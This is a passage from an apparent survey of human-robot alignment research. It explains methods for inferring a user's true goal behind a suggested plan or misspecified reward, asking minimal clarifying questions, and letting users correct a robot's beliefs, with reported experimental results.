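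Neither conforming nor explaining gets the user what they want. The robot might match the suggested plan as closely as it can by fetching the ladder, leaving it by the cupboard and making tea with the poor leaves. If it explains that it can't climb, the user learns about this limit but still gets bad tea. The robot should work out that the user wants the good leaves and look for another way to reach them.

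The formal definition of explicability can't capture the problem because it uses the goal in the user's model, which here is just to have tea. If the user knows about the poor leaves, the plan that uses them may be optimal in that model and therefore perfectly explicable.

### Finding the goal behind a suggested plan

Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has a plan that achieves it but not the true goal. The robot knows the stated goal, the person's suggested plan and the person's model of the robot. It must achieve the true goal while asking as few questions as possible.

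The algorithm first works through the suggested plan in the person's model. The true goal must be among the facts that would hold at the end, because the person believes the plan achieves it. In the tea example, these facts include having tea, having used good leaves and having used the ladder. If the robot can make all of them true, it does so without asking the person any questions.

If the robot can't, it asks about individual facts, such as whether the user would mind if it didn't use the ladder. A general question such as "Is that all you need?" wouldn't work, because people leave out things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as tea containing water.

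To choose its questions, the robot looks for facts that would explain why the person suggested such a costly plan. It gives each fact f a probability proportional to

exp(−β · |C(suggested plan) − C(best plan for the stated goal and f)|)

The costs come from the person's model, and β represents how consistently the person chooses low-cost plans. Suppose the ladder plan costs 6 and the lowest-cost way to make any tea costs 3. If the lowest-cost way to make tea with good leaves also costs 6, the fact that the tea has good leaves accounts for the plan's full cost and has a weight of 1. If a fact would be true even of the lowest-cost tea, it leaves 3 of the plan's cost unexplained, so its weight is about 0.05 when β is 1. The robot combines these probabilities with an estimate of how much each answer would help it decide whether the goal is achievable.

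The robot stops asking when it can achieve everything the person has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or when it learns that the goal is impossible. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 of 8 possible questions. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems it asked none, because it could reproduce everything the person expected. It saved very few questions in Blocksworld, where it asked an average of 7.3 of 8 in one problem. The researchers simulated the people by deleting one fact from each goal and removing parts of the robot's model at random.

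Mechergui and Sreedharan contrast this with explicable planning. An explicable planner tries to match the behaviour people expect, while theirs tries to match the expected outcome and may use a plan that looks nothing like the one the person suggested. The person might therefore need an explanation of how the robot got the good leaves.

### Reading a reward as evidence

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) applied the same idea to rewards, the numerical scores that designers use to tell a robot what to pursue. They start with the person's expectations about where the robot will go and treat each one as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. For example, the robot must visit its destination at least once and must never visit a flower bed.

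The person chooses a reward that would satisfy these expectations if their model of the robot were right. The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy under the robot's own model can violate at least one of them. The robot should look for an expectation-aligned policy, which satisfies the expectations under its own model, even if that policy doesn't earn the highest reward.

In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the supervisor has confused them. The robot can't act after pressing a switch, so the reward has to be attached to the press. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the unsafe switch, so no reward is correct in both models. The expectation that the robot should end up safe, however, applies to both. If the supervisor could reward the safe state directly, the confusion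 about the switches wouldn't matter.

The algorithm reconstructs the expectations in three steps:

1. It finds the policies that the person would consider optimal under the stated reward. States that none of these policies visits might be forbidden, and states that all of them visit might be goals.
2. It looks for a policy in the robot's model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possible goals.
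3. If there isn't one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid world, the largest with 144 squares. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and the average time stayed under four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which estimates the person's true reward, used no questions and violated about one to six expectations on average. The new method is guaranteed not to choose a policy that violates any. As printed, though, its formula requires only that the robot visit each goal at least zero times, which every policy does, so the intended requirement must be more than zero.

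Both alignment methods assume that the robot knows the person's model, and the tests used simulated people who always answered correctly. In practice, a robot would often be unsure why the person expected something else. If the commander insists on the corridor, they may not know about the debris, or they may want the robot to check the corridor for survivors. Reporting the debris would help in the first case, but in the second it could lead the commander to give up a search that the robot didn't know was part of the task.

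### Letting the user correct the robot

Besch and colleagues address this problem by allowing corrections in both directions. Their robot helps people with severe motor impairments, who control it together with its software. When it doesn't offer an action that the user wants, the user can ask why. The robot searches its records for one of five reasons:

- It doesn't know that kind of object.
- It knows the object but hasn't detected one in the scene.
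- It hasn't learned the action.
- A precondition of the action isn't met.
- It can perform the action after all.

The robot doesn't need a full model of the user, because it can infer what the user believes from the question. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup evidently thinks the robot can see one.

The user can accept the robot's explanation or disagree with it. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the robot has missed an object, a model that interprets images looks for the object in the camera view and suggests moving the wheelchair to see it better. If that fails, the user can guide the arm to the object so that the robot can record it. The user can't teach the robot a new skill or a new kind of object in this way.

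Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. Before they added the dictionary, it explained undetected objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 78.8% of the time. Its recovery suggestions were right 78.1% of the time. An image-and-language model without access to the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. The researchers operated the physical robot themselves and left a user study for later work. The system doesn't yet explain why one plan is better than another, so this work doesn't address the choice between conforming and explaining.

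Accepting corrections too readily is risky. When a user disagrees about a missing object, the robot checks the camera image, but it overwrites the state of a drawer on the user's word alone. If the user is wrong, the robot replaces a true belief with a false one, as the commander did with the plastic sheet. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) recommends that robots add explanations to their own knowledge once people have validated them. This is safe only if those people are able to judge whether the explanations are correct.

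Suppose the robot mistakes a plastic sheet for debris, but the commander has a live camera feed that shows the corridor is clear. The robot reports debris, the commander replies that the corridor is clear, and the robot corrects its map. The corridor now costs 2 in both models, so the robot takes the route the commander expected without losing any efficiency. The commander's map hasn't changed.
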